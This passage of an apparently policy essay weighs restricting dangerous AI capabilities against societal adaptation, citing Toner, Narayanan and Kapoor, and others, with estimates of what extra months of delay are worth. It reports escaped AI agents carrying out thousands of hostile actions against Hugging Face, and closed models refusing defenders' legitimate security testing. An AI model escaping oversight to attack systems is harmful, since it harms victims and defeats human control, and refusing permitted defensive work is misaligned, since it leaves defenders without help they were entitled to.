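Toner accepts that the danger is real but thinks permanent restriction would fail. Governments may be able to limit who builds the world's best model, because doing so takes more and more computing power. But a terrorist needs only a fixed level of ability, and the computing power needed to reach any fixed level keeps falling. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

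She suggests treating the lag between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Much of the preparation doesn't involve AI. Governments could plan how to recover from a major attack, stockpile protective equipment, pay for a vaccine that works against every kind of flu, and help power and water companies change their security practices.

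The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, so better forecasts lengthen it just as slower releases do. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. If Anthropic had warned the maintainers of critical software at once, they would have had 185 days before GLM-5.3 instead of 143, without any need to slow Z.ai down.

Toner also supports limited efforts to delay the spread. In her experience, many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to want something similar, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. They are often at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control as about terrorists, and she thinks the debate would be less bitter if they said so.

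Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation by the point at which it takes effect. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, defence keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples include, respectively, international agreements to prosecute the attackers, AI tools that find and repair software flaws, and backup power for hospitals. The invasion curve covers only defence, because laws can't deter a pest. Avoidance and remedy are therefore options for managing AI that pest managers mostly lack.

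Their paper presents adaptation as a complement to restriction and recommends that developers release leading models in stages, to give society more time. Climate policy similarly combines cutting emissions with preparing for the warming that countries can't prevent. About 27% of climate spending goes to adaptation.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, are more hostile to restriction. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email could come from an advertiser or a fraudster. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work against fraudulent emails whichever model wrote them.

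Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction creates a single point of failure. If a country relies on keeping a capability secret and the weights leak, it has no other defence ready. If thousands of services depend on a few approved models, one weakness affects all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But they concede that open release could make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course.

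### What changed in 2026

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting them would backfire unless this changed. They were more cautious in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

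Their main conclusion is still that restriction can delay the capability's spread by a few months at most, so the urgent task is to use that time. They point out that software security has survived a similar jump before. For years, free tools have automatically found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders adopted them widely. This is a useful precedent for finding flaws but a weaker one for Mythos Preview, because most of those tools left people to do the hard work of building a complete attack.

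Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments haven't invested more in resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. Restriction also puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find satisfying. This is a serious problem for advocates of adaptation. If governments are unlikely to fund adaptation, it is unfair to compare restriction as it works in practice with adaptation as it would work with proper funding.

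The companies moved closer together on whether to ban open models. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, several technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and IBM, signed a letter supporting open weights (Davison 2026, *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company had never advocated a ban. His *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries more that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States does, whether or not they publish it.

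Anthropic and Nvidia have less in common than the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests. Amodei praises only harmless models, and the hard question is what to do about the others. Each company also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who want to run open ones.

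### Open release as a defence

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the greater danger is that only a few companies have powerful AI, according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026). His evidence was the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's escaped agents carried out 17,600 hostile actions within hours. His staff turned to the open model GLM-5.2 because closed models refused to help. He also wants AI companies to be required to share full records of what escaped agents did.

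Delangue has an interest too, since Hugging Face distributes open models and Goodtech reports that Nvidia has bought it. But his example describes a real problem, because a company under attack can't wait several days for a developer to approve its account.

In reply, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI said that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". SaferAI had tested how readily models help with hacking and with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. This result supports both men, because criminals would get the same help from GLM-5.2 as Hugging Face did, and an honest defender without special approval might get the same refusals from Claude as SaferAI did.

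Another argument for openness compares open models to open-source software, which anyone may inspect and improve. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that this makes open models safer than closed ones. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, think this is only partly right. More people can look for weaknesses in an open model, but they usually can't see its training data, so they often can't trace a weakness to its cause. They also can't submit corrections for the next version the way programmers can with Linux.

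Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more chips and control the software under attack. AI that can write convincing scam messages has been available for several years, and it hasn't transformed crime as many people feared. Saxe wants developers to make their best hacking models widely available with monitoring, because he expects serious attackers to avoid a monitored service. He also wants American companies to release more open models. Monitored access is much easier to justify than open release, because it gives defenders the tool without giving attackers a private copy. By his own account, attackers can also remove an open model's safeguards and train it further, which could make it more useful to them than a closed one.

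### How much a few extra months are worth

Supporters of restriction and of adaptation can both cite the short lag. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the little time gained would not justify strict controls. A supporter of restriction could reply that the lag is short because nobody controls open releases.

The value of extra time depends on how long the defensive work takes. Suppose open models are five months behind, and a new law extends the gap to eight. A repair that takes one month gains nothing, because it would have been ready anyway. A 12-month programme that progresses steadily would be 67% complete when the capability spread, instead of 42%. A five-year programme, such as replacing old control computers across a power network, would be 13% complete instead of 8%. Doubling the speed of the five-year programme would bring it to 17% without the law.

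Extra months are therefore most useful for work that takes slightly longer than the existing lag, such as installing finished repairs in hospitals. Money and staff probably matter more for work that takes years.

One government acting alone also probably could not add three months. The United States can hold back American releases, but the open model that came closest to Mythos Preview was Chinese, and China's draft export rules would still allow most open releases. Unless the two countries cooperate, a restriction might mainly affect whose open model attackers use.

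### Whether defenders can keep up

Saxe is probably right that defenders have more people and chips in total, but these are spread very unevenly. A small hospital can't borrow Mozilla's engineers, and an attacker can choose to target the hospital instead of Mozilla. Papadatos's objection that attackers adapt faster than defenders is strongest for targets like this. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about which targets are weak. They want experts to use AI to test schools, hospitals, small businesses and power grids for weaknesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry.

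The adaptation buffer is also more complicated than it looks, because new capabilities keep arriving. If an important one appears every four months and society needs 12 months to adapt to each, defenders will always be dealing with three at once. Toner says she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also accepts that the buffer could be too short even for a single threat if critical infrastructure proves very hard to overhaul.

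Some defences, such as Mozilla's redesign of Firefox's sandbox, help against several threats at once. A hospital with a backup generator and paper records can keep treating patients whether an attack disables its power or its computers. Such measures are a better use of a short buffer than fixing individual flaws.

### Harms that leave no chance to adapt

Societies usually adapt by learning from harm. Britain reduced pedestrian deaths with speed limits and safety campaigns after many people had died, and it took decades to act against smoking. Bernardi and colleagues warn that learning from harm can fail with AI, because new risks may appear faster than institutions can respond and some damage may be permanent.

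An engineered pandemic is the clearest example, since the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. Defenders would have to prepare from forecasts and tests alone, as Microsoft's researchers did with DNA screening. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that even with advice from an AI, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make all of these harder to get without restricting models, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI. This reply is persuasive as long as somebody controls the materials and equipment and AI can't replace most of the practical skill.

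Loss of control over an AI system is harder still. Toner deliberately leaves it out of her argument. People have long experience of new technologies in the wrong hands, but none of machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a catastrophe speculative and would rely mainly on the same defences as for misuse. Records of past hacking and species invasions can't settle whether they are right.

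When a harm is large and irreversible, a delay can be worthwhile even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose a capability would create a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people. Postponing its spread by six months would prevent 50,000 deaths on average. Supporters of open release would need to show that openness saves at least as many lives in those six months, for example by speeding up vaccine research. If the capability mainly helped thieves break into company networks, a much smaller benefit would justify open release.
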